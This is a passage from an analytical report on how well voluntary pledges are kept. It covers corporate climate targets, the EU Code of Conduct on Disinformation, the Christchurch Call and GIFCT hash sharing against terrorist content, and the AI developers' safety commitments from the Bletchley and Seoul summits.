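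Shell's reasons were that it was uncertain how quickly the world would move away from fossil fuels and that it now planned to sell less electricity. The first is arguably a new fact about the world, but the second was Shell's own business decision. By the definitions used earlier, Shell weakened its 2030 target and withdrew its 2035 target, and the next firm test of its 2050 promise will now come later.

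Google's revision is harder to classify. In its 2024 environmental report, Google said its 2023 emissions were 48% higher than in 2019, mainly because of electricity for data centres and emissions in its supply chain. It also said it was no longer maintaining carbon neutrality in its operations, which it had claimed since 2007, partly by using offsets. It kept its goal of net zero by 2030, and DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* still listed that goal a year later.

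Google withdrew a standing pledge while its emissions were growing quickly. But people who doubt that offsets cancel out emissions could see the change as more candid, because Google gave up a claim that had made its emissions look smaller than they were. The 2030 goal is a harder test, since it requires Google to halve its emissions from the 2019 level, and in 2023 they were rising.

### When revising a target is honest

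Andrew Jones argues in The Conference Board's report that "recalibration isn't automatically a rollback". A company may set a target before measuring its suppliers' emissions, then find they are twice what it assumed. It may buy a competitor, or depend on a technology that arrives late. FedEx, for example, pointed to the limited supply of low-carbon aviation fuel, and Jiang and colleagues note that its disclosure drew other companies' attention to the problem. If investors and campaigners treated every revision as a broken promise, companies would have good reason to choose targets they were sure to meet, or to say nothing when the facts changed.

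This defence is sound for individual cases but does not fit the overall pattern very well. New facts should sometimes make a target easier to meet, as when solar power becomes cheaper, yet companies in the Harvard database lowered their ambition nearly three times as often as they raised it. They may have been too optimistic at the start. But if announcing an ambitious target improves a company's ratings and weakening it later brings no penalty, the company has little reason to correct that optimism before the announcement.

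A company that honestly revises a target should at least make the change visible. It can say which fact changed, keep the old target on the page and report progress against both. The meatpacker JBS instead recast its 2040 net-zero pledge as "never a promise", as quoted by DevelopmentAid. Many changes go unnoticed because, as *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes, companies edit a target or narrow its scope without announcing it.

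Outsiders are only now building the records they need to catch this. Harvard opened its database to the public in September 2026, according to the Salata Institute's *Harvard launches tool tracking corporate climate targets in U.S. public markets* (2026), and Net Zero Tracker plans to launch a tool in early 2027 that tracks weakened targets.

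## A reporting code backed by a regulator: the EU code on disinformation

Online platforms that sign the European Union's code on disinformation choose their own promises, but they must explain any change in a public document and report on their work every six months. A company that sets its own emissions target can usually change it without telling anyone. Since July 2025 the largest platforms' promises have also been subject to yearly independent audits. In January 2025, with the audits approaching, those platforms cut the number of measures they subscribed to by 31%, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The group promotes democracy and has signed the code itself.

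### From self-regulation to co-regulation

Platforms and advertising bodies agreed the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. The European Commission, the EU's executive, assessed the code and in May 2021 published guidance on fixing its shortcomings. In June 2022, 34 signatories, including companies, fact-checkers, researchers and campaign groups, presented a stronger version with 44 commitments, divided into 128 specific measures. The measures cover advertising next to false content, political advertising, fake accounts, tools for users, data for researchers and cooperation with fact-checkers.

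The Commission did not endorse the 2022 text, but the signatories had written it to fit the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. In January 2025 they asked for it to be formally recognised as a code of conduct under the Act. The Commission and a board of national regulators agreed in February, and recognition took effect on 1 July 2025. According to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's *The Code*, the text hardly changed. Recognition changed its legal role by making it part of a system of co-regulation, in which a regulator recognises an industry code and uses it to judge whether companies comply with a law.

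### How platforms choose and report their promises

Each signatory lists the measures it will carry out for each of its services in a "subscription document". A signatory may leave out measures that are irrelevant to a service if it explains why. It may later drop a measure that is no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable", after discussing the change with a Task-force chaired by the Commission and made up of signatories and public bodies.

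Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months, and other signatories once a year. Signatories publish all their reports on one public website, the Transparency Centre. Wiggin, a British law firm, counts 111 qualitative questions and 42 numerical indicators in the reporting template. On data access, for example, a platform describes how researchers can apply and reports how many do, how quickly it answers and how many it accepts. Democracy Reporting International found that these reports were the only source of figures on how many requests for public data under the DSA each large platform had approved or rejected.

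The reports are much less useful for finding out whether disinformation has decreased. In 2023, the European Commission announced a pilot in which a company called TrustLab measured the prevalence and sources of disinformation in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. But the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that in February 2025 the Commission and the board were still calling on signatories to put such indicators into practice. A platform can therefore report how many warning labels it applied without anyone knowing whether users saw fewer false claims.

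### What adherence earns and what leaving costs

The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections and public debate. Following the Code counts as one possible way to reduce them. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) calls it a "significant and meaningful benchmark" of compliance for platforms that keep their commitments. Following the Code therefore gives a platform a better defence if the Commission investigates, but not immunity.

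A company can leave the Code by notifying the Task-force. Democracy Reporting International reads the Act to mean that refusing to take part without a valid explanation can count against a platform, and that a platform that drops a measure must show that its alternative works at least as well. The point about refusal comes from a recital, which explains the law but does not itself create a duty.

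A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Insider's *Еврокомиссия обвинила Meta в нарушении законодательства ЕС из-за дипфейков и мошеннической рекламы*, which reports on a case about scam advertisements. For Meta, which took in more than $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would exceed $12 billion. But a platform that breaks a commitment in the Code can be fined only if the Commission also finds that it failed in its legal duties, so the expected penalty for one broken commitment is far smaller than the maximum.

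Recognition did more to raise the chance of detection. Auditors now check each large platform's commitments every year, and a platform with a negative finding has a month to act on the auditors' recommendations and report back. One weakness is that each platform monitors its compliance against benchmarks it supplies itself, and these can differ between companies.

### Twitter leaves

Twitter (now X) was one of the signatories that published the first reports under the 2022 Code in early 2023, according to EU Reporter's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*. It withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company, and the other signatories could not fine it or make it stay.

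The Commission eventually fined X under the Act in December 2025. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, identifies this as the first non-compliance decision under the law. The breaches included an inadequate public database of advertisements and, according to Windwehr (2026) in *Geschichten aus dem DSC-Beirat*, poor access to data for researchers. The Code covers similar subjects, but X was not fined for withdrawing from it, since the Act imposes these duties on signatories too.

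In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's corrective plan. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that X promised a better advertisement database and free access to public data for eligible researchers. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, and the Commission clarified several points that X had to consider. X has six months to make the changes. It must then submit an outside audit and carry out all of the audit's recommendations.

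X thus took on binding duties in two areas where the remaining signatories had cut their voluntary commitments, but only three years after it left the Code. The European Commission records that X has stayed in the EU's companion code on illegal hate speech, which has the same kind of audit, so the prospect of an audit has evidently not always kept X out of a code.

### What platforms delivered before the audits

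The most detailed study of compliance, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), covers January to June 2024, a year before recognition. Botan and Meyer carried it out for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. It examines eight commitments across seven services belonging to Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok. Two reviewers assessed each service's report against fixed criteria and compared its claims with outside sources where possible.

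Of the 32 grades, eight for each company, only four were high, while 16 were partial and 12 low. Google earned two of the high grades, for cooperating with fact-checkers and building their work into its services, and TikTok earned the other two, for media literacy and data access. All eight of Microsoft's grades were low, although Botan and Meyer caution that its services carry different risks. Even the better reports included little evidence of the measures' effects. TikTok, for instance, published figures on how often users cancelled a share, but no overall assessment of what its measures achieved.

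These grades measure how complete and verifiable the reports were, so the study also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries about how well the measures worked. The grades and the experts' ratings sometimes conflict. The experts rated TikTok's support for researchers as poor, despite its high grade for reporting on data access. They rated Meta's as excellent, although its reports on research had earned only partial or low grades. A good report is therefore weak evidence of good conduct. The survey also has limits, because the experts belonged to or worked with the Observatory and gave impressions rather than measurements.

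*The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), reviewed the platforms' reports for the second half of 2024. The network concluded that no platform fully complied with the commitments on fact-checking. It considered Meta's programme the best in many respects, while LinkedIn relied on a single fact-checking partner for all of Europe. It also found that YouTube had made no effort to integrate fact-checking, whereas the earlier study gave Google a high grade. Part of the difference may be that Botan and Meyer graded YouTube and Google Search together. The network's members also have an interest in the outcome, since the Code asks platforms to contribute fairly to the cost of their work.

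### The cut in January 2025

Before recognition, the large platforms submitted new subscription documents, which the Commission published on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International compared them with the 2022 versions. It counted four commitments as separate measures, for a total of 132, and recorded how many each of 11 services had adopted. Adding up its figures by company gives the following totals, in which a measure counts once for each service that adopted it:

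| Company | Services | Measures adopted in 2022 | Measures adopted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | 1 | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | 3 | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | 4 | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| Total | 11 | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The 31% figure understates the loss, because measures aimed at disinformation fell by 44%, from an average of 44.5 per service to 24.8. The average service had adopted about 53 measures by 2025, but 28 of these concerned the running of the Code, such as reporting, the Transparency Centre and the Task-force. Measures to support fact-checkers fell most, by 64%, followed by those on political advertising (55%) and help for researchers (52%).

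Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn dropped every fact-checking measure. Google argued that the measures were not an appropriate or practicable way to reduce the risk on its services, according to Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments*. LinkedIn said they were disproportionate to its risks. But Democracy Reporting International points out that LinkedIn's 2024 risk assessment had rated the risk from election misinformation as high and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its safeguards.

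TikTok kept some fact-checking measures on condition that similar services did the same. Meta kept nearly all of them on Facebook and Instagram but warned that it would keep reviewing whether they applied. If Meta withdrew, TikTok could therefore withdraw too. The shared pledge was supposed to stop companies undercutting each other, but it would then give TikTok a reason to follow Meta.

### Did the audits drive the cuts?

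The timing suggests that they did, since platforms rewrote their promises just as they asked for a status that would make those promises auditable. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping measures on media literacy and safe design, and complained that such terms were too vague. Democracy Reporting International replied that the Code's questions and indicators make its commitments easier to audit than the broad duties in the Act.

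The pattern of cuts also broadly fits the incentive condition. Once auditors are likely to notice a broken promise, a company that doesn't expect to keep a promise is better off dropping it. Microsoft had the worst grades for 2024 and made the deepest cuts. Every platform dropped the commitment to develop, fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers' requests for sensitive data, and none had earned a high grade on it. But TikTok had some of the best grades and still cut more than a third of its measures, and Google gave up fact-checking commitments on which the Observatory had graded it highly.

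Google, Microsoft and TikTok explained some of their cuts by saying they no longer needed the measures on political advertising, because they banned such advertisements or soon would. Those measures account for about a fifth of the total reduction, and without them the fall is still 28%. The argument is also incomplete, because a platform must identify political advertisements to enforce a ban. Democracy Reporting International found that political actors evaded TikTok's ban during Romanian elections.

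Politics may also have mattered. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the US, and the incoming Trump administration opposed European rules for American platforms. But Meta, which had objected most publicly, made the smallest cuts, so politics alone is a poor explanation. Most likely, the coming audits led companies to reconsider their promises, and the political climate made those promises easier to drop.

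A shorter list of promises could be an improvement if platforms dropped only the ones they had never meant to keep. EFCSN agrees that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years, but it objects to them abandoning those commitments while still presenting themselves as signatories. The practical effects of the cuts are now harder to find out, because a platform that drops a measure no longer has to report on it under the Code.

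### The free-speech objection

Zuckerberg said fact-checking had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship, according to Boursorama's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine* (2026). Much of what the Code covers is lawful, including false claims by people who believe them. Critics can reasonably worry that a platform will suppress lawful posts to please a regulator that can fine it. Recognition of the Code made this worry more serious. In 2022 the Commission could say it had not endorsed the text, but since 2025 it has used the Code as a benchmark for legal compliance.

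The Commission replies that the Code fights disinformation "while fully upholding the freedom of speech". The text requires signatories to interpret every commitment in line with EU fundamental rights law and to balance conflicting rights proportionately. Many of its measures do not restrict posts. For example, a public database of political advertisements gives voters more information.

The reply is less convincing for fact-checking, since Meta reduces the visibility of some posts that fact-checkers mark as false, and the Commission's assurance does not prove that these decisions are always right. But the objection does not explain why platforms halved their promises to researchers, because giving a university access to data does not remove anyone's posts. LinkedIn and Google also justified their cuts mainly on grounds of relevance, practicality and proportionality.

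### The first year under audit

Platforms have kept reporting under the new status. Their first reports, published in March 2026, covered July to December 2025, and a second set followed on 24 September. In the second set, Meta said it had removed 5,455,002 advertisements from Facebook and Instagram between January and June. It attributed 67,225 of these removals, about 1.2%, to breaches of its rules on misinformation or inauthentic behaviour. Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026) points out that the figures do not show how many such advertisements Meta missed or how many people saw them. Platforms still record their measures in different ways.

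The audits have so far revealed less than the code's new status seemed to promise. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating, because the regulators had information the auditors could not see. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, gave no opinion on three areas of TikTok's compliance. None of the five themes that Scott and Jahangir draw from the 2026 documents concerns the disinformation code, although companies had not yet published all of the documents.

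KPMG (2026) reports that negative opinions across all DSA audits fell from 11% to 6% between the first and second rounds. Those rounds largely predate recognition of the Code, so their results cannot substitute for audits of it. The decline might reflect better compliance, or companies learning what auditors want to see.

Staying in the Code has not protected platforms from enforcement. TikTok made binding commitments on advertising transparency, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. In November 2026 the Commission also accepted binding commitments from Meta, which must let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* reports that the disinformation part of the same investigation, which began in April 2024,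 remains open. A Commission spokesperson said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in the remaining areas.

The law may still be discouraging further withdrawals. By the end of June 2026, Meta had not introduced Community Notes in the European Economic Area. These are the user-written corrections that replaced its US fact-checkers. If Meta left the fact-checking commitments, it would have to defend the replacement to a regulator, and AFP reports that several studies have found such notes less effective against disinformation than professional fact-checking, though Meta says they often appear faster. But Meta has also moved slowly outside Europe, and began testing the notes in Latin America only in September 2026.

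That deterrent depends on companies believing the Commission will act. Quaritsch (2026), in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, argues that American political support and threats of trade retaliation may weaken platforms' incentive to comply. After receiving a full year of reports, the Commission announced talks with the large signatories about how they are carrying out their commitments, but by September it had not set a date.

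## Shared tools and crisis protocols against terrorist content

Terrorist content is less contested than the speech covered by the EU's disinformation code, since almost nobody defends a video that a terrorist made of his own murders. In 2019 online companies promised to keep such videos off their services, and they still use the shared database and emergency procedure they built for doing so. But footage of a 2022 attack in Buffalo, New York, reached millions of people, and nobody has measured how many more would have seen it without these tools.

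### What the Christchurch Call promised

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Sharing4Good's *Christchurch Call* reports that the video had about 4,000 views before it was removed. Copies then spread widely. Exactly two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a summit in Paris. There, 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies adopted the Christchurch Call, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*.

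In the text of the Christchurch Call, governments promised to enforce their laws against terrorist content, tackle causes of extremism such as inequality, and encourage news media not to amplify attackers' material. Companies promised to:

- take measures "seeking to prevent" uploads of terrorist content, and remove it immediately and permanently
- reduce the particular risk from livestreaming
- let users appeal against removals
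- publish measurable figures on what they detect and remove
- review whether their algorithms push users towards such content

Governments and companies also promised to develop a shared crisis protocol and to help smaller platforms. The Call has no deadlines or penalties, and nobody is assigned to check compliance. A company that is "seeking to prevent" uploads can also claim to be keeping its promise even when videos get through.

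New Zealand's government funded the Call's secretariat until mid-2024, when a new Christchurch Call Foundation in Wellington took over. By then the Call had 56 governments and 19 online service providers, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Christchurch Call Foundation* (2024), which records a grant of $1 million over two years. The Carnegie Corporation and the Canadian government have also contributed. The move made the Call formally independent of New Zealand's government, and it now relies on grants.

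### An industry body with its own staff

Much of the practical work falls to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017 in response to how the Islamic State group (ISIS) was using social media. After Christchurch, the companies turned it into a non-profit organisation with its own staff, which began operating independently in 2020. It had 39 members at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Seven had joined that year, including TikTok, Snap and the AI developer Anthropic.

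To join, a platform must publicly ban terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to respecting human rights. It must also support civil society groups that oppose extremism and show a "desire to explore new technical solutions", which it can do by expressing interest in the database. These requirements cover policies and procedures, and none of them sets a standard for how quickly a member must remove a video.

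The founders have provided most of GIFCT's funding. In 2024 members contributed a total of $3.2 million. GIFCT (2025) lists the contribution for "leadership" members as more than $750,000, while other members chose how much to give. If the three companies then on the board each paid at that level, they supplied at least 70% of the total. GIFCT made membership dues compulsory in 2025.

### How companies share hashes

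The database holds no videos. It contains "hashes", strings of numbers that a computer calculates from a file and that work like fingerprints. The process is as follows:

1. A member finds a terrorist image, video or document on its own service and calculates the hash.
2. If the item fits GIFCT's shared criteria, the member uploads the hash with a label saying why it belongs there. It passes on no information about the user who posted the item.
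3. When someone uploads a file to another member's service, that service calculates its hash and compares it with the database.
4. If the hashes match, the second company flags the file for a person to review.
5. The company then decides under its own rules whether to remove the file, restrict it or leave it up.

GIFCT's criteria at first covered only groups on a UN sanctions list, chiefly al-Qaeda and ISIS. In 2019, after the Christchurch attack, GIFCT added footage filmed by attackers, and it later added manifestos and branded propaganda.

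By the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, around 123,500 more than a year earlier. They represented about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Many hashes belong to near-identical versions of the same item, and the number of distinct items hardly changed during the year, so the increase doesn't mean that members found 123,500 new pieces of propaganda.

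GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that use the database or are connecting to it. TikTok, Snap and Roblox, which joined in 2025, are not on the list.

### The incident protocol

The database cannot match a new livestream until someone has hashed it, so after the Christchurch attack GIFCT members developed the Content Incident Protocol to spread the first hashes quickly. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) lists four conditions for activating it. A terrorist or mass-violence event had to be ongoing, the attacker or an accomplice had to have produced video of it, the video had to show murder or attempted murder, and it had to be on a member's platform or so widely available that it was bound to get there.

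During an attack, GIFCT staff and members share news and look for footage. If any footage meets the conditions, the board formally decides whether to activate the protocol. GIFCT then alerts all its members and the government of the affected country, and members upload hashes under a label for that attack. GIFCT closes the incident when attempts to upload new versions have died down, then debriefs with governments and civil society groups.

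In September 2025 GIFCT replaced the protocol with a similar procedure called the Perpetrator Content Incident. It also created two other alerts, one for attackers who leave a large online trail but no footage, and one for confused or open-ended events. GIFCT and its members shared news of 113 violent incidents in 2025 and formally activated a response 14 times. Only two of those activations, for stabbings in Finland and Russia, opened the database to hashes of an attacker's footage.

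### Halle, Buffalo and later attacks

The first activation of the finished protocol came on 9 October 2019, when a gunman livestreamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. The Buffalo attack of 14 May 2022 provides a better test because several organisations recorded what happened:

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:00 pm | The attacker shares links to his online diary, and 15 people click on them. |
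| 2:30 pm | He begins shooting at a supermarket, streaming on Twitch. |
| Within two minutes of the first violence | Twitch cuts the stream. |
| 4:52 pm | GIFCT activates the protocol. |
| 6:31 pm the next day | GIFCT closes it, after members have added hashes for about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos. |

The protocol started nearly two and a half hours after the Buffalo shooting began, although GIFCT says that it and its members were already in contact by then. The start time of the shooting comes from *Agnostic About Extremism* by ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and hate. The details about the diary come from *The Buffalo Attack* by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

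The shared database played no part in Twitch's fast response, because no hash of the video existed yet. The database was meant to stop the copies. In the Counter Extremism Project's *Tech Companies Fail To Stop Buffalo Attack Video From Proliferating Online*, Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who advises the campaign group, said companies had been "widely unsuccessful" at stopping them and that millions of people had watched and shared the footage. ADL reported that copies stayed online for days, although Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube were all members.

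GIFCT acknowledged that two tools it had promised in 2021, for hashing PDF manifestos and web links to terrorist content, were not ready when the Buffalo attack happened. The first mattered because the attacker had published a manifesto, much of it copied from the Christchurch gunman's. Without hashes for links, members also had no shared way to catch posts that linked to copies on services outside the group. This form of leakage is hard for a voluntary group of companies to prevent.

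Hash counts for individual attacks give a rough idea of how much work members have done since:

| Attack | Hashes in the database, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Christchurch, 2019 | 90,772 |
| Halle, 2019 | 32,258 |
| Buffalo, 2022 | 46,280 |
| Udaipur, India, 2022 | 119,764 |
| Louisville, US, 2023 | 3 |
| Odintsovo, Russia, 2025 | 6,652 |

These hash counts don't measure copies or views. Louisville's three hashes could mean that platforms stopped the video before it spread, or that members uploaded hardly any hashes. GIFCT said its Buffalo figures show that people made many attempts to produce new variants, not how far the footage travelled.

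### Why companies took part

Taking part costs large companies very little. GIFCT spent $215,588 on the database and incident response in 2025, out of total expenses of $3.2 million, though members also pay their own moderators and engineers. Companies give up almost no revenue by removing footage of a massacre, and they risk public disgust if they leave it up. The saving S in the incentive condition is therefore small, whereas a soy trader that kept its pledge had to turn away crops it could have sold at a profit.

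Companies also need each other's information, since people whose video is removed from one platform upload it to another. A member that uses other companies' hashes without adding its own is free riding, but it still removes copies, so it does less damage than a free rider in most other pledges. Companies could agree on the material because it was narrowly defined and widely condemned. Each company also made its own final decision about what to remove.

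The promise to review algorithms could have cost companies much more, because recommendations keep users on a service. The shared tools do nothing to fulfil it. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* (December 2024) still described the Call's work on algorithms as building tools to study how algorithms affect radicalisation.

### Who checks the database?

No outside auditor regularly checks whether the hashed content matches its labels. An audit would be difficult because nobody can easily turn a hash back into a picture, GIFCT does not store the originals, and members keep them only for limited periods. GIFCT commissioned START, a US terrorism research consortium, to review the database in 2024. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes the result as recommendations for improving transparency and accuracy, which is useful but falls short of a regular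 independent audit.

Other public records also need checking. GIFCT's report for 2024 counts seven activations of its incident framework that year, but its next report lists only five of them, omitting those for Mumbai and Aleppo.

The lack of an audit matters because one company's mistake can spread to many others. About three-quarters of the hashes labelled for behaviour are labelled "glorification of terrorist acts". Applying that label takes more judgement than identifying a murder video, since a journalist or human rights group may post the same clip to document a crime. GIFCT replies that a new hash never triggers automatic removal on another platform, and that members must allow appeals. Members can also comment on each other's hashes. Only about 2% of hashes have any comments, so although nearly all the comments agree with the label, they are weak evidence about the rest. Nobody has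 published an estimate of how much lawful material companies remove because of the database.

Critics also object that the companies largely oversee themselves. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent seats on GIFCT's board, which decides when to activate the protocol, while governments and civil society groups only advise. GIFCT has responded by adding up to two elected seats, which Discord and Twitch hold for 2026. It also offers to help members meet its criteria, but this does not penalize those that fail to meet them.

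X, formerly Twitter, had left the board by the time GIFCT published its 2024 report, and it gave up its membership in 2025. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its internal safety work, and thanked it for its contributions. The other members could not make a founding signatory stay, as with the disinformation code.

### The EU's one-hour rule

X still has to obey the EU's Regulation 2021/784 on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, a few weeks after the Buffalo attack. An authority in any member state can order a hosting service to remove an item within one hour of receiving the order. A company that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The law thus turned one of the Call's promises, "immediate" removal, into a legal duty with a fixed time limit and a penalty.

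The European Commission had proposed the regulation in September 2018, before the Christchurch attack. EU lawmakers were already working on a binding rule when companies signed the Call, and the signing did not stop them. The public reaction to the attack encouraged companies to sign, and the threat of regulation may have as well, but the two motives are hard to separate.

Hash sharing is still useful with the law in place. A removal order covers content that an official has already found, but hundreds of distinct variants of the Buffalo attack material appeared in little more than a day. Matching can catch copies before any official sees them, though companies still share hashes voluntarily.

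### What can be called success

Companies kept their promises to build a crisis protocol and expand the shared database, and both have lasted. But they did not keep terrorist footage off their services after the Buffalo attack, so they failed to deliver the immediate removal they had promised in the case with the best evidence. The tools very probably stopped some copies, because a match flags a file that a moderator might otherwise miss, but their effect on the number of people who saw the footage is unknown.

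To judge whether the shared hash database limits the spread of attack videos, researchers could follow the same video on platforms that use the database and on similar ones that don't. They would need to know how many uploads each platform blocked, how long the other copies stayed up, how many people watched them and how often users won appeals. GIFCT's annual reports give the number of hashes, not these figures. Simply comparing Christchurch with later attacks would not settle the question, because such attacks are rare, the videos differ, and companies improved their own detection over the same years.

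## What became of the AI summit commitments

While companies that signed the Christchurch Call built tools together, developers at the AI summits mostly promised to write and publish their own safety rules. Twenty companies have signed the main pledge, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Twelve have published a safety framework, a policy describing which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. The other eight missed the deadline and had still not published one at the latest count. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and wrote the first such policy, dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind.

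The table applies the six outcomes to each pledge as of early October 2026:

| Pledge | What companies promised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Eight practices, such as testing models and protecting their weights | Often unclear, because companies published evidence for only about half of what they promised |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | To let governments test models before release | Slow start; at least two developers later gave a US institute access |
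| Seoul summit, May 2024 (publication) | To publish a safety framework by February 2025 | 12 companies met the deadline or were a few weeks late, and eight missed it; California has since absorbed the duty into law for large developers |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 (stopping) | Not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough | Formally stands; Anthropic withdrew its own version in 2026 |
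| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | To share data on how people use AI, and to evaluate models in more languages | Too early to classify |
| White House, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside assessment and board oversight | Too early to classify |

### Testing before release

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The magazine cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models by late April 2024.

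Wang and colleagues, who checked company documents up to the end of 2024, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had later made separate agreements giving the equivalent US institute access to test their models directly. Those agreements were with a different government, so they don't show that all four developers kept the Bletchley promise.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The UK and South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024, and it produced a more detailed pledge. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, names 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu. They promised to:

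- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and monitor how close their models come to them
- explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, and what they will do if a model reaches one
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds
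- give staff the responsibility and resources to carry this out
- report publicly on what they have done, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it

They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

It is easy to check whether a company published the promised document by the promised date, but the promise to stop is much harder to check because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. Two companies could train equally dangerous models, and only the one with the stricter threshold would have to stop.

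The text also has several loopholes. It covers only "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory whose models lag behind may never have to stop anything. Companies can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. They can also change their approach, as long as they publicly explain why. The text names no one to monitor compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the commitments.

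### Who published a framework

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the UK government added four companies to the list. MLex (2025) identifies them as Nvidia, the US start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

The main count of frameworks comes from METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models and proposed this kind of policy in 2023. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 companies that had published a framework, although xAI's was only a draft. Nvidia then published one, and in March 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared all 12, so the companies that published after the deadline were only a few weeks late.

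Nobody else had joined them by December 2025. Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes eight of the 20 as having failed to honour the commitment, although it relies on METR's count.

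A broken promise to publish is easier to notice than an abandoned emissions target. If nobody can find a company's framework, that is good evidence that the company missed the deadline.

The deadline probably encouraged some companies to publish. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies, and its comparison seven months later covered 12. But Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the pledge cannot have prompted it. Companies may also have been preparing for laws that would require a framework.

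A published framework can still leave out much of what the company promised. The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison records three elements that correspond roughly to the Seoul text:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
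| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft and G42. This test may be slightly too strict, because the Seoul text also allows other thresholds, such as those based on risk estimates.

The Midas Project, a US watchdog group, was more critical. It said in a press release that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept the promise (reproduced in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). The companies it named included Mistral AI, which had not published a framework, and Meta and xAI, which had.

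### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed assessment of the 12 frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives a supporting quotation and reasons for each score.

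Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
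| Overall | 18% | 54% |

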